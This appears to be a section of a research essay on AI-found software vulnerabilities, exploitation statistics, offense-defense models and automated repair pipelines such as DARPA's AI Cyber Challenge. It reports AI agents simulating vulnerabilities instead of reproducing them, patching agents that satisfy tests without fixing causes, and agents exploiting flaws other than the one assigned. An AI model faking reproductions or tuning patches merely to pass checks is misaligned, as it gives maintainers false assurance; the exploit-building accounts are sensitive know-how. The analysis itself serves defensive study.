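### What AI does with minor flaws

SyzScope needed specially built analysis tools, but AI models can now do similar work and then write an exploit. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a Linux bug that Syzkaller, the fuzzer behind syzbot, had found in 2024 and labeled an out-of-bounds read. The kernel also wrote to memory using the same faulty position, and Mythos Preview used that write to build an exploit that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. The bug already had a patch, and the exploit required a permission that most well-secured machines don't give to ordinary users.

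Herr and Schneier said skilled attackers can combine flaws that would be of little use separately. The model also did this, and Carlini and colleagues report nearly a dozen Linux exploits that combined two, three or four vulnerabilities.

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could write exploits for 898 real vulnerabilities, each supplied with an input that triggered it. One bug in Chrome's JavaScript engine crashed only a special version for developers and caused a harmless error message in the normal one, but GPT-5.4 found a way to use it to run its own code. This worked only with the usual protections off, and across the whole test, those protections stopped most of the exploits that had worked without them. Mythos Preview exploited 157 of the vulnerabilities with the protections off, and 45 of those exploits still worked with them on.

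Wang and colleagues also found that a verdict of "not exploitable" can be unreliable. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often gave up early after deciding that a flaw could not be exploited, and they succeeded on only 7 and 12 of the 898, respectively. A defender who relied on either model to dismiss flaws would have dismissed many that a stronger model could exploit.

#### Using AI to rank flaws

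Defenders can use the same abilities to decide which findings to leave unfixed. In *Re: 432 Linux kernel CVEs*, Alsawaf (2026) had Claude models assess all 481 Linux kernel CVEs published in the first three weeks of July 2026. Alsawaf, who works on the kernel at the Linux distributor CIQ, considers CVSS scores nearly useless for finding the flaws that matter. Copy Fail, a flaw that did matter, scored only 7.8.

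Cheaper models dismissed most of the CVEs, and a more expensive one studied those that still looked serious:

| Step | CVEs assessed | Dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| Read the CVE's description and other basic data | 481 | 214 |
| Read the fix | 267 | 204 |
| Studied in detail how an attacker could use the flaw | 63 | 36 |
| Tried to refute the remaining findings | 27 | 18 |

The final ranking, which is part of the last step, left nine flaws that are serious for systems with particular hardware or settings. None required an emergency patch for everyone. The whole assessment cost about $192, or 40 cents per CVE, so ranking published flaws may no longer need much of an expert's time.

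The method is better at catching exaggerated ratings than missed dangers. After the early steps, the models rechecked only flaws they still considered serious, and the errors that Alsawaf reports finding were mostly overratings. Some of the models' reasons for dismissing flaws are also weak. They dismissed one flaw with "escalation potential" because Linux developers had already fixed it, but a fix doesn't protect a machine until somebody installs it, and publishing it can help attackers.

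Alsawaf also had the models check whether any of the flaws became more serious in combination, and they found no convincing case. However, the check covered only combinations among these 481 flaws. An attacker could combine one of them with any older flaw that the target has not patched.

People don't agree on severity either. In a comparison by Carlini and colleagues, outside security experts mostly agreed with Claude's ratings, but the maintainers in Garrity's comparison gave high ratings to far fewer flaws than Claude did. The maintainers may know more about how people use their software, or they may be underestimating what an attacker could do with it. The SyzScope results lend some support to the second explanation.

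### What the exploitation data leave out

Coverage includes only attacks that somebody notices. Until late summer 2019, the data would have shown CVE-2019-2215 as unexploited. Careful attackers who choose a few victims are the least likely to appear in the data, and they may also prefer flaws that rankings place low. If attackers had secretly exploited another 20 of the 2025 flaws, and only one of those had been in the top 5% by EPSS, the coverage of that top 5% would have been 28% instead of 40%.

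Counts of flaws known to be exploited vary widely. Recorded Future found 446 in 2025, while Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* mentions evidence of exploitation for around 12,000 every month. The larger figure probably includes automated attempts against old flaws, many of which fail. A company that wants to know which flaws could harm it needs a measure broader than the first and narrower than the second, and neither source provides one.

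The data also reflect what attackers chose while other options were available. Attackers use only 1% or 6% of flaws, but they need only enough to reach their victims, so the rest may still be usable. If every company fixed the flaws at the top of the EPSS list, attackers would have a reason to try those further down. In ExploitGym, Mythos Preview broke into the target in 69 cases by using a different flaw from the one it was given, and GPT-5.5 did so in 90. Sometimes the agent looked for another flaw after deciding that the assigned one was unusable.

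Criminals who attack thousands of companies have little reason to respond to one company's patching, and the many attempts against ten-year-old flaws suggest that they often don't need to change methods. Fixing the commonly exploited flaws therefore gives a company real protection against them. But an attacker who wants to get into that particular company will look for whatever it has left unfixed. AI makes this search easier, so past exploitation rates may underestimate future ones.

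### What defenders have to fix

Defenders can safely leave a flaw unfixed if they have a specific reason to think attackers can't use it on their systems. For example, they may not have the affected hardware, or the faulty feature may be turned off. A low score is a weaker reason. It can justify waiting for the next routine update, but not ignoring the flaw permanently, because the score may change or someone may find a way to combine the flaw with another.

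Most companies would therefore do best to immediately fix flaws that attackers are already using, then those with high EPSS scores in systems that outsiders can reach. They can leave the rest for regular updates, which often fix many flaws together. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) describes SSVC, a framework that replaces the single score with decisions of this kind, based on factors such as how exposed a system is and what its failure would do to the business. Maintainers have to decide before any EPSS score exists, so they need to find out what a bug lets an attacker do, or at least give priority to types of bug that often turn out to be serious.

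This schedule still leaves companies with a lot of urgent work. Jan Schaumann, whose message Alsawaf was answering, objected that if an AI model picks out a dozen urgent kernel flaws one day and another 25 the next, "you haven't won much." Alsawaf's figure of nine in three weeks is more manageable, but it covers only the Linux kernel.

Premise 4 should therefore say that defenders must fix the flaws attackers could use against them before attackers do, and must also fix many others because they can't reliably tell which ones attackers could use. In the 2025 data, a company that followed EPSS made 120 fixes for each flaw that attackers later used, and still missed 60% of those flaws.

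## Whether discovery without validation favors offense

All four premises are partly true, but they don't settle whether a large increase in candidate findings helps attackers more than defenders. That also depends on how many of the candidates attackers could exploit, how fast each side works through them, and how long a confirmed flaw stays usable.

### An illustration with 1,000 candidates

Suppose a tool reports N candidates, K of which attackers could exploit, and both sides check the list in random order. The exploitable flaws divide the list into K + 1 stretches of equal average length. An attacker must get through one stretch to reach the first exploitable flaw, which takes (N + 1)/(K + 1) checks on average, as in the earlier example with 500 candidates. A defender who wants to find all K flaws must get through K stretches, which takes K(N + 1)/(K + 1) checks on average.

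| Exploitable flaws among 1,000 candidates | Attacker's checks | Defender's checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 501 | 501 |
| 10 | 91 | 910 |
| 100 | 10 | 991 |

If K flaws are exploitable, the defender needs K times as many checks to find them all as the attacker needs to find one, so the attacker has no advantage when only one flaw is exploitable. Real defenders need slightly more checks than this, because they can't tell when they have found the last exploitable flaw and have to check the whole list.

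The ratio increases when the tool finds more exploitable flaws, but it doesn't depend on N. If the tool reported another 9,000 candidates, all of them false, the attacker would need 909 checks and the defender 9,092. False reports therefore increase both sides' work in the same proportion, although an attacker may be able to handle 909 automated checks much more easily than a volunteer maintainer can handle 9,092.

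Better ranking can help both sides equally or mainly help the attacker. If all ten exploitable flaws were among the first 100 candidates, the attacker would need 9 checks and the defender 92, so the ratio would still be ten. If only nine were in the first 100 and the tenth was somewhere among the other 900, the attacker would need 10 checks and the defender about 550. A defender who stopped after 100 checks would still have removed nine of the ten flaws, and an attacker with the same list would then have to search the other 900 candidates for the last one.

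A check may also take more work for one side than the other. If each of the attacker's checks takes c times as much work as each of the defender's, the ratio of the defender's total work to the attacker's is K/c. With ten exploitable flaws, building and testing an exploit would have to take ten times as much work as confirming a candidate to cancel the attacker's advantage. Attackers can reduce this work by first confirming candidates as a defender would, then building exploits only for the real ones.

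One fix can protect every user, which helps the defender. The defender makes the 910 checks once, even if the program has a million users. If 20 groups of attackers each made 91 checks, they would make 1,820 in total, twice as many as the defender. But only one group has to succeed before the fix arrives, and it can then try the same exploit on every user.

#### Who gets there first

Counting checks leaves out time. Suppose both sides start together, each in its own random order, and the defender fixes each exploitable flaw on reaching it. If the defender checks r times as fast as the attacker, with r at least 1, the attacker has a 1/(2r) chance of reaching any given flaw first. The attacker's chance of reaching at least one of K exploitable flaws first is about 1 − (1 − 1/(2r))^K.

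| Defender's speed | 1 exploitable flaw | 10 exploitable flaws | 100 exploitable flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the attacker's | 50% | 99.9% | almost 100% |
| 10 times as fast | 5% | 40% | 99% |
| 100 times as fast | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |

With ten exploitable flaws, the defender would have to work about 7.5 times as fast as the attacker to have an even chance of reaching them all first. If both sides instead use the same tool and follow its ranking, a slightly faster defender reaches every flaw first, and a slightly slower one reaches none of them first. A company that scans its code before release has a head start, so it could reach them all first even with slower checks.

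### When both sides search harder

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, worked out what happens when attackers and defenders both put more effort into finding flaws. They made three simplifying assumptions: the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, nobody introduces new flaws during the search, and each side's discoveries grow in proportion to its effort until it has found everything. If a system has V vulnerabilities, the attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, the attacker can expect to hold this many zero-days:

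zero-days = A × (V − D) / V

If the attacker and defender put equal effort into finding flaws, the number that only the attacker has found peaks when each side has found half of them, then falls to zero as both find the rest. Garfinkel and Dafoe compare this to building a wall along a border. Half a wall is nearly useless because the attacker can go around it, but a complete wall leaves no gaps. The number rises and falls in the same way in Anderson's example of Paddy and Brian if both men test more.

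Their formula treats a flaw as gone once the defender finds it. To include validation and repair, suppose the defender confirms and fixes only a share s of the flaws found. The formula becomes A × (V − sD)/V. For a system with ten vulnerabilities, the attacker's expected zero-days are:

| Flaws each side finds | Defender fixes all | Defender fixes half | Defender fixes an eighth |
|---|---|---|---|
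| 1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.8 | 4.7 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 4.8 | 7.2 |
| 10 | 0 | 5.0 | 8.8 |

If the defender fixes half or less of what they find, the number of zero-days keeps rising until both sides have found everything, so the later phase, in which more searching helps the defender, never begins. This is the best theoretical support for the argument that discovery without validation favors offense. Attackers also fail to turn some flaws into exploits, but that reduces every number in the table by the same proportion without moving the peak.

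Garfinkel and Dafoe's analysis shows that defenders benefit when both sides find more of the same flaws. They thought this overlap might be greater among users of automated tools than among people searching by hand, so they considered the short-term effect of automation ambiguous. In the long run, they thought defenders would clearly benefit if tools found the great majority of flaws faster than programmers introduced new ones.

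These analyses treat everybody with an interest in patching as a single defender who invests as much as the attacker. Murphy and Stone object that this doesn't describe the many companies that invest little in security and can't respond quickly. In the formula, a company that never installs fixes has a D of zero, whatever the software's developers find, so every flaw the attacker finds stays usable against it.

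### Faster discovery and slower installation

A product could also have so many flaws that neither side gets close to finding them all. Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, described a search with this formula:

flaws found per week = C × t^−α

Here t is the number of weeks since the search began, C is roughly the number of flaws found per week at the start, and α measures how quickly the search gets harder. If α is greater than 1, the total number of flaws found has a limit; if it is smaller, the total grows indefinitely, which can't be literally true but may be a good description for many years.

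Lohn and Jackson used earlier studies to estimate the starting rate of discovery and α, which sets how quickly that rate falls. A simple fuzzer found flaws very quickly at first but had an α between 2 and 4, so in the model it stops finding anything new after a few months. Participants in a bug bounty program started with about six flaws a week and had an α of around 0.4. By the formula, they would still find about one every two weeks after ten years.

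AI could make a search faster, which would raise C, or more creative, which would lower α. A tester who started at the human rate with a tenth of the human α would still find nearly five flaws a week after ten years. Lohn and Jackson therefore thought a faster tool would be better for removing flaws before release. A more creative tool would keep supplying flaws for defenders to manage and attackers to exploit. Current AI models probably have some of this creativity, since they found hundreds of flaws in Firefox even though Mozilla already fuzzed it.

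#### After disclosure

Lohn and Jackson also modeled the race between patching and exploit development after a flaw is disclosed. They calculated the share of systems that are exploitable by multiplying the share without the patch by the chance that an exploit exists. Using data from before 2022, they found that the exploitable share peaks at 41% on day 55 and is still 8.5% after a year. These figures apply to flaws disclosed before a patch is ready, which were 22% of the total.

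Installation causes most of the delay. In their data, it takes about 100 days for half of the systems to adopt a typical patch. Their formulas give the following results for day 100:

| Change | Systems exploitable on day 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| Exploits and patches written instantly | 50% |
| Patches installed five times as fast | about 10% |
| All of these changes | 3% |

If AI wrote exploits and patches instantly, attackers would gain more than defenders, because half of the systems would still be unpatched, and all of those would be exploitable. CSET, the Georgetown University research center where Lohn and Jackson worked, puts the increase in exposed systems at 30% in a one-page summary. It also claims there that installing patches five times as fast would cut the number exposed on day 100 by 400%, which is impossible. The number falls to about a quarter according to the formulas.

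The period in this model starts at disclosure, when somebody has usually already confirmed the flaw. Slow patch installation would therefore help attackers even if validation took no time or effort.

### Backlogs in theory

*When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) models the backlog of flaws awaiting repair. In the model, real, actionable findings arrive at a rate that depends on how many undiscovered flaws remain and how much AI speeds up the search. The backlog grows whenever findings arrive faster than a team can repair them.

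An invented example shows why growth in the repair backlog can be temporary. Suppose a company's software contains 2,000 undiscovered flaws. The company finds 1% of them each week, and new code adds 20 more, so the total stays the same. The team can repair 50 a week, more than the company finds. AI then makes discovery four times as fast, so the company finds 80 flaws in the first week. The backlog grows to about 230 after 17 weeks. But the company finds fewer flaws each week as fewer remain undiscovered, and the team clears the backlog after about 40 weeks, when around 800 undiscovered flaws remain.

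If the team could repair only 20 a week, the backlog would grow toward 1,500 and stay there. In the long run, even a very good search tool can't find flaws faster than programmers introduce them. The team will eventually catch up only if it can repair flaws faster than new code adds them. AI could make this harder if companies also use it to write much more code.

Faghani's model makes discovery look worse than it is, because it counts only flaws in the backlog toward the risk of a break-in and ignores undiscovered ones. In the model, a company that found no flaws would be perfectly safe. This might be reasonable if attackers learned about every flaw as soon as the defender did and never found one themselves, but attackers do find zero-days. So although the simulation can show how an overloaded team increases risk, it isn't evidence that less discovery would be safer.

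#### Repair and segmentation

Faghani simulated networks of 260 connected systems to compare ways of reducing the damage. The abstract states that in networks dominated by a few hubs, segmentation can reduce the spread of a break-in more effectively than faster repair alone. Segmentation means restricting the connections between systems, so that an intruder in one can't easily reach the others. The results for such a network, with discovery eight times as fast as normal, contradict this:

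| Defense | Systemic risk | Largest connected group of compromised systems |
|---|---|---|
| Repair capacity doubled | 0.657 | 0.587 |
| Segmentation | 0.828 | 0.790 |
| Both | 0.623 | 0.548 |

The second measure was 0.838 with no additional defense, so segmentation reduced it only slightly. Doubling repair capacity did much better on both measures, and the differences are far larger than the reported margins of error. Faghani reran this comparison after revising the model, so the claim in the abstract may come from an earlier version. Doubling a team's capacity may also cost far more than cutting the strength of connections by 60%, so the comparison doesn't show which defense is better in general.

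### When patching faster isn't enough

In *Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026) reached almost the opposite conclusion about discovery, because they assumed that a flaw can attract attackers from the moment it exists. In their model, the defender discovers the flaw after a random delay and queues it for patching. Meanwhile, each attacker using the flaw may attract others, for example by sharing an exploit.

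They compare three rates. The first is how fast the number of attackers grows. The others are how fast defenders discover a flaw and how much patching capacity they have left after keeping up with new flaws. The expected number of times attackers exploit a flaw is finite only if attackers grow more slowly than both of the defender's rates. In their main example:

| | Starting values | Both sides twice as capable |
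|---|---|---|
| Growth in attackers | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Defender's discovery rate | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Spare patching capacity | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| Expected exploits per flaw | 34 | unlimited |

Doubling both sides' abilities makes the defender's position much worse. Spare patching capacity rises sixfold, since the number of new flaws stays the same, but discovery becomes too slow to keep up with the growth in attackers. The chance that a flaw is still undiscovered after time t falls as e^(−0.5t), while the number of attackers grows as e^(0.55t). A few flaws that stay hidden for a very long time therefore attract so many attackers that the average number per flaw is infinite.

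Patching even faster wouldn't help at that point, but slightly faster discovery would. By the formula in Cosandal and colleagues' paper, raising the discovery rate from 0.50 to 0.60 lowers the expected number of exploits to about 13, compared with the original 34.

The average can be unlimited only because the number of attackers can grow forever. Cosandal and colleagues also tried a version in which attackers gradually lose interest, and the expected number stayed finite. The unlimited average is best understood as a warning that a small change in one rate can have a very large effect.

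### What the models assume

The four models disagree partly because their authors made different assumptions about who gets the better tools and when a flaw becomes dangerous:

| Model | Who gets better tools | When a flaw is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Garfinkel and Dafoe | Attackers and defenders equally | When only the attacker has found it |
| Lohn and Jackson | Whoever is searching; exploit writers and patchers separately | When an exploit exists and a system lacks the patch |
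| Faghani | Defenders find flaws faster, and attackers write exploits faster | While it is in the defender's backlog |
| Cosandal and colleagues | Both sides, by separate amounts | From the moment it exists until the patch |

None of the models includes the defender's work of checking false reports. Faghani removes false reports before the repair queue, and even the formula for an overloaded triage team counts only real findings. The models therefore test only part of the argument, whether faster discovery of real flaws favors attackers.

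False reports could make a large difference to a busy team. In the first example by Cosandal and colleagues, new flaws use 80% of the patching capacity. If the same people also had to check false reports, and this added more than about 5% to the time needed for each real flaw, their spare capacity would fall below the attackers' growth rate of 0.15 and the expected number of exploits would become unlimited. A team that was only half busy could easily absorb the extra work. Validation matters most to defenders who are already close to their limit, as many open-source maintainers are.

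### What attackers exploited in 2026

If faster discovery favors attackers, they should be exploiting more flaws or exploiting them sooner. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) covers January 2025 to August 2026. Markovic reports that monthly CVE publications more than doubled during 2026, from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Google saw attackers exploit 0.23% of the flaws disclosed that year.

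That small percentage makes the change look less important than it is. Google counted 141 exploited flaws in eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The monthly averages are:

| | 2025 | January to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited flaws | 10.6 | 17.6 |
| Exploited flaws that Google rated high-risk | 2.3 | 9.4 |
| Zero-days | 8 | 11 |

Monthly disclosures of flaws rose by roughly four-fifths, from about 4,200 in 2025 to 7,600, and the number exploited each month rose by two-thirds. Attackers therefore exploited almost the same share of disclosed flaws as before. If AI had mostly added trivial flaws, that share should have fallen sharply.

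Attacks on high-risk flaws grew fastest, to about four times the earlier rate. Greig (2026) explains in The Record that Google gives this rating to flaws that have a notable, direct effect without major obstacles and that attackers can usually exploit reliably on a wide scale. Attackers would prefer these flaws if they had more to choose from, but the counts can't show whether wider choice is why they used them.

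Google attributes most of the growth to n-days. If the totals include zero-days, n-days rose from about three a month to between six and seven. That fits its analysts' suggestion that using AI on n-days may be more efficient for attackers.

#### VulnCheck's count

VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) reports less alarming figures. It lists 495 flaws that attackers were first known to exploit in the first half of the year, 10% more than in the previous six months, while the number of published CVEs grew by 45% over the same period. Attackers exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, compared with 194 in a half-year group from 2025 and 196 in one from 2024.

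VulnCheck describes this early exploitation as steady. Its breakdown by timing shows a change within the total, though:

| First evidence of exploitation | All of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 256 | 116 |
| 1 to 31 days after publication | 80 | 75 |
| Later | 548 | 304 |

During half of 2026, attackers began exploiting almost as many flaws in the month after publication as they did during all of 2025. Exploitation on or before the day of publication became slightly less frequent, and the median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days to 80. These figures fit Google's account that attackers are using published information faster.

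They fit less well with the increase in zero-days that Google reported. The two categories differ, since a patch may come out before the CVE, and each company sees different attacks. It is still unclear whether zero-day attacks are becoming more common.

#### Flaws that AI found

VulnCheck also examined 1,061 vulnerabilities that AI had helped find, and attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%. The list combines data from the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative with a record of flaws reported through Anthropic's Project Glasswing, kept by Garrity, who wrote VulnCheck's report (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*). Garrity concluded that AI-found flaws were no more likely to be exploited than others, because the rate for all flaws was 1.4%.

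The two percentages measure different things. VulnCheck got 1.4% by dividing all 495 newly exploited flaws by the number of CVEs published in those six months, but 30% of the exploited flaws had been public for over a year. If attackers exploited only about 200 of the roughly 35,000 new CVEs within 31 days, the early exploitation rate for new flaws was around 0.6%. The 1.3% rate for AI-found flaws could therefore be above average.

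That would not be surprising, since Google reports that half of the flaws AI probably discovered let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of the others. Google's researchers attribute this mainly to people directing the tools at important infrastructure. However, some of the 1,061 flaws had been public for longer than 31 days. With only 14 cases, the underlying rate could also be from about 0.8% to 2.2%.

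The list also provides little evidence of how attackers use AI, because it consists mostly of flaws that researchers or vendors found and made public. A criminal who uses AI to find a flaw has no reason to report doing so, and Google notes that CVE records have no standard label for flaws found with AI.

### Why the counts differ

Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* counts 239 exploited flaws for the first half of 2026, almost three times the 82 on CISA's list.

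| Source | Period in 2026 | What it counts | Exploited flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | January to August | Flaws both disclosed and exploited in the period | 141 |
| VulnCheck | January to June | Flaws of any age with new evidence of exploitation | 495 |
| Flashpoint | January to June | Flaws in its own catalog of active exploitation | 239 |
| CISA | January to June | Flaws in the US government's catalog | 82 |

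The age of the flaws explains part of the gap between Google and VulnCheck. Only about 420 (47.7%) of the 884 flaws that VulnCheck added in 2025 had identifiers from that year, but that is still more than three times Google's 127. Coverage probably explains much of the rest. VulnCheck gathers reports from many organizations, some of which specialize in the website software WordPress. A third of VulnCheck's 495 flaws were in systems for managing website content, mostly WordPress plugins. Google may not see attacks on obscure plugins, or may not include other organizations' reports of them.

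All the 2026 figures are also likely to rise. Google Threat Intelligence Group warns in its review of 2025 zero-days that its numbers may change as people discover past incidents. In VulnCheck's data for early 2026, 61% of newly exploited flaws had been public for more than 31 days before anyone saw an attack. Google's count would therefore not yet include most of the flaws from the record July and August disclosures that attackers will eventually use. Comparing 2026 with 2025 too early could understate the increase.

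A rise in CVEs partly measures how much validation and repair defenders are doing. CyberScoop reports that Microsoft's July 2026 security update covered a record 622 vulnerabilities, up from the previous record of 206 in June. Microsoft had confirmed these flaws and was fixing them. The figures exclude candidates that nobody has checked, such as most of those from Project Glasswing.

### Competing explanations

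Garrity interprets the data as mildly good news. He thinks that, for now, giving defenders advanced models is more likely to help them strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws before the software's makers do. The decline in exploitation on or before the day of publication supports this view. But his data end in June, before Google's two busiest months, and provide little evidence about what happens once a patch is public.

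Another possibility is that attackers already had more flaws than they could use because trained attackers were scarce, as Murphy and Stone describe. More disclosures would then have little effect until AI eased that shortage. If so, the number of victims should grow faster than the number of exploited flaws, as attackers use each flaw against more organizations. None of the counts can be used to test this, because they count an exploited flaw once whether it was used against one company or hundreds.

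This is also why the data can't settle which side benefits overall. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that the balance can refer to spending, damage or difficulty, among other things, and questions whether an overall verdict is very useful. 2026 looks worse for defenders in terms of difficulty, because attackers exploited published flaws sooner. Nobody has comparable figures for both sides' spending or for the total damage.

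Evidence from 2026 suggests the argument needs correcting, because attacks increased most on flaws that defenders had already confirmed, disclosed and usually patched. Attackers may still be getting zero-days from unchecked candidates without anyone noticing, but the visible growth came after validation, before users had installed the fix. Faster validation could add to this growth by producing more patches for attackers to study, unless users also install them faster.

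## Automating the defender's checks and repairs

If defenders fall behind because machines report flaws faster than people can check them, machines could check the reports too. Automated systems can already confirm many kinds of flaws without human help and write patches for them. How much this helps depends on what the automated checks establish and how much work they leave for people.

### From a suspected flaw to a tested patch

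For the photo library, a fully automatic pipeline might work like this:

| Step | In the photo example | What success shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build the software | Compile the library with a sanitizer | There is a working copy to test | Whether real sites use the same version and settings |
| Run the proof of concept | Give the parser the 100-byte photo | The parser accepts the input | Whether an outsider could supply it |
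| Detect the violation | The sanitizer reports a read past the end of the buffer | The mistake in the code is real | Whether it matters for security |
| Merge duplicates | Group this crash with the one from the thumbnail generator | The two crashes look related | Whether one fix would stop both |
| Propose a patch | Compare the caption length with the bytes remaining | There is something to test | Whether it addresses the cause |
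| Check the patch | Rebuild, rerun the photo and run the library's tests | This photo is now harmless and the tested features still work | Other malicious photos and untested features |

*Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) describes a typical version of the last two steps. An AI agent edits the code, and after each edit a separate program compiles the project with a sanitizer, replays the crashing input and runs the existing tests. If a check fails, the agent receives the error output and tries again, for up to 150 turns. The run ends when a patch passes all three checks.

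The agent therefore keeps trying until its patch passes the checks, whether or not it has found the cause. Suppose it makes the photo parser reject any photo with a stated caption length over 1,000 bytes. The parser now rejects the 100-byte photo with a stated caption length of 5,000 and still opens ordinary photos, so the patch passes. An attacker can still trigger the bug by changing the stated length to 900.

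#### Getting the software to run

Building someone else's software can be harder than triggering a flaw in it. *ReproBench* (2026) gave AI agents only a CVE identifier and asked them to set up the affected software and reproduce the vulnerability. Only 5.3% of CVE-model pairs succeeded. In 45.3% of runs, the agent simulated the vulnerability instead of reproducing it, which is not evidence about the real program. CNCF complained about the same practice in reports sent to maintainers.

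*FORGE* (2026) cites similar problems with an earlier system, CVE-GENIE. Of its attempts on 841 flaws, 110 failed during setup and another 198 ran out of time or money.

*NICE* (2026) reports more encouraging results. An agent using a cheap model wrote recipes that set up the vulnerable software, carry out the attack and test whether it worked. Each attempt was limited to 90 minutes and $2, and an independent evaluator accepted 60 of 110 recipes. Anyone can rerun an accepted recipe without paying for a model again.

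The maintainers of the photo library would rarely have this problem, because they already build and test it after every change.

### Flaws without an automatic test

Illegal memory access is unusually easy to confirm. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's researchers chose memory flaws for their early searches because crashes and sanitizers show conclusively whether a flaw is real.

Websites have no equivalent of a sanitizer that covers every kind of flaw. *Ulysses* (2026), which describes a system for building proofs of web flaws, notes that it can be hard to tell whether a candidate exploit triggered the vulnerability. A strange response from the server might mean the attack succeeded, or it might just be an error page.

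One answer is to test for what the attacker gains. *Antiproof* (2026) uses a separate check, called an oracle, for each capability an attacker might want. For the photo site, somebody could put a secret file on a test server, and the oracle would accept a proof only if it returned the file's contents. People have to review each oracle carefully, but only once per capability instead of once per candidate. They also review a reusable test environment for each configuration of the target. If 1,000 candidates shared five oracles and three environments, people would have eight things to review.

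This doesn't work when nobody has defined what should count as an attack. Suppose any signed-in user of the photo site can open any album by typing its number into the address bar. Nothing crashes, and the server runs its code as written. This is a flaw only if the albums are supposed to be private.

SRLabs' *AI-generated code, AI-generated findings, and the verification bottleneck* calls such business logic the highest-risk gap. SRLabs sells security audits, so it benefits from the view that experts are still necessary, but maintainers describe the same difficulty. In a message archived by Openwall (2026), one maintainer complains that most bug reports now come from people who don't use the software and have little idea which behaviors violate a trust boundary. A model given only the code may have no more information about those boundaries than they do.

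Software can test for many logic flaws, but only after people have written down what the program should forbid. For example, the developers of a site with private albums could create two accounts and check that the second can't open an album belonging to the first. SRLabs recommends at least one such test for every change that affects logins, permissions or payments.

Even a correct proof may not settle whether a flaw matters. Stenberg mentions that all 45 supposed vulnerabilities curl received in November 2026 came with programs to reproduce them. The maintainers accepted only five.

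### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a large public test of these pipelines called the AI Cyber Challenge. In the final in August 2025, seven teams entered systems that had to find and patch flaws in real open-source software with no human help. *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes how it worked. The organizers planted 63 flaws in C and Java projects. They based most of these on past vulnerabilities but wrote them fresh so that the AI models could not have seen them in training. The systems ran for about 143 hours, and each team could spend $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on AI models. A patch earned up to six points and a proof of a flaw up to two, with deductions for slow or inaccurate submissions.

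DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives the teams' combined results:

| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 37% | 86% (54 of 63) |
| Planted flaws patched | 25% | 68% (43 of 63) |

The teams patched 68% of the 63 flaws, or 80% of those they found, and took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch. DARPA mistakenly describes the 68% as a share of the flaws that teams identified.

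The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA initially counted 18, with 11 patched, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, with 12 patched. DARPA then paid the finalists to use their systems on important open-source software. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the finalists had found 83 more vulnerabilities by March 2026.

#### What $152 paid for

DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task and compared this with bug bounties of hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, a task means one success, which can be a proof, a patch, a verdict on somebody else's report, or a bundle linking these. The teams spent $359,000 in total, including $82,000 on models. At $152 each, that would be about 2,360 successes, so many of them must involve the same flaws.

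Dividing the total by the 43 patched flaws gives about $8,300 per flaw. A single defender would probably pay less, because seven teams were working separately on the same code. But $152 is not the price of finding and fixing an unknown flaw.

#### Where the systems failed

Every scored project in the competition came with build tools and harnesses (small programs that feed inputs to the code under test), so the systems did not have to do some of the hardest preparation. When Zhang and colleagues later ran an ordinary fuzzer on the vulnerable harnesses for up to six hours, it found 34 of the 63 flaws. The teams' systems found 22 that the fuzzer did not, mostly because language models could work out complicated file formats and conditions that random changes to an input almost never satisfy.

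Many failures had mundane causes. One flaw caused a crash only the second time the program ran, so systems discarded valid proofs if they tried each one only once. The organizers ran each proof 100 times. The usual sanitizer could not detect another flaw, and only one team's system used a sanitizer that could. The program Wireshark took so long to build that the winning system ran out of time to patch a flaw that one of its own agents could fix under laboratory conditions.

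Merging duplicates was difficult too. One program contained five flaws in the same function, and their crash records differed only by line number, so systems that grouped crashes by function treated the five flaws as one. Four teams used a more reliable method when they submitted patches. They tested which proofs each patch stopped, then looked for the smallest set of patches that stopped them all. This is close to Kim and colleagues' definition of a duplicate. The method depends on good patches, because a patch that disabled the photo parser would make every flaw in it look like a duplicate.

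The systems were also better at confirming true reports than at rejecting false ones. The organizers sent them 13 warnings, five of them false, from tools that analyze code without running it. Systems that relied on proofs could not reject any of the false warnings, because failing to trigger a flaw doesn't show that there isn't one. The winning system accepted two of the false warnings after matching them with proofs of other flaws. Two teams had a model judge the warnings instead, which gave the right answer on 10 of the 13 for one team and 9 for the other.

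A pipeline based on proofs leaves defenders with both confirmed and undecided findings. They can reasonably deal with the confirmed ones first, but some of the undecided ones will be real flaws that the pipeline couldn't trigger.

### Patches that pass every test and are still wrong

Zhang and colleagues also tested two simpler patching agents, both using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. They gave each agent a working proof of every planted flaw, checked the patches automatically, and had two people review those that passed. Liu, Li and colleagues similarly reviewed patches from their own system, *ContraFix* (2026), which used the small model GPT-5-mini on 200 known C and C++ flaws.

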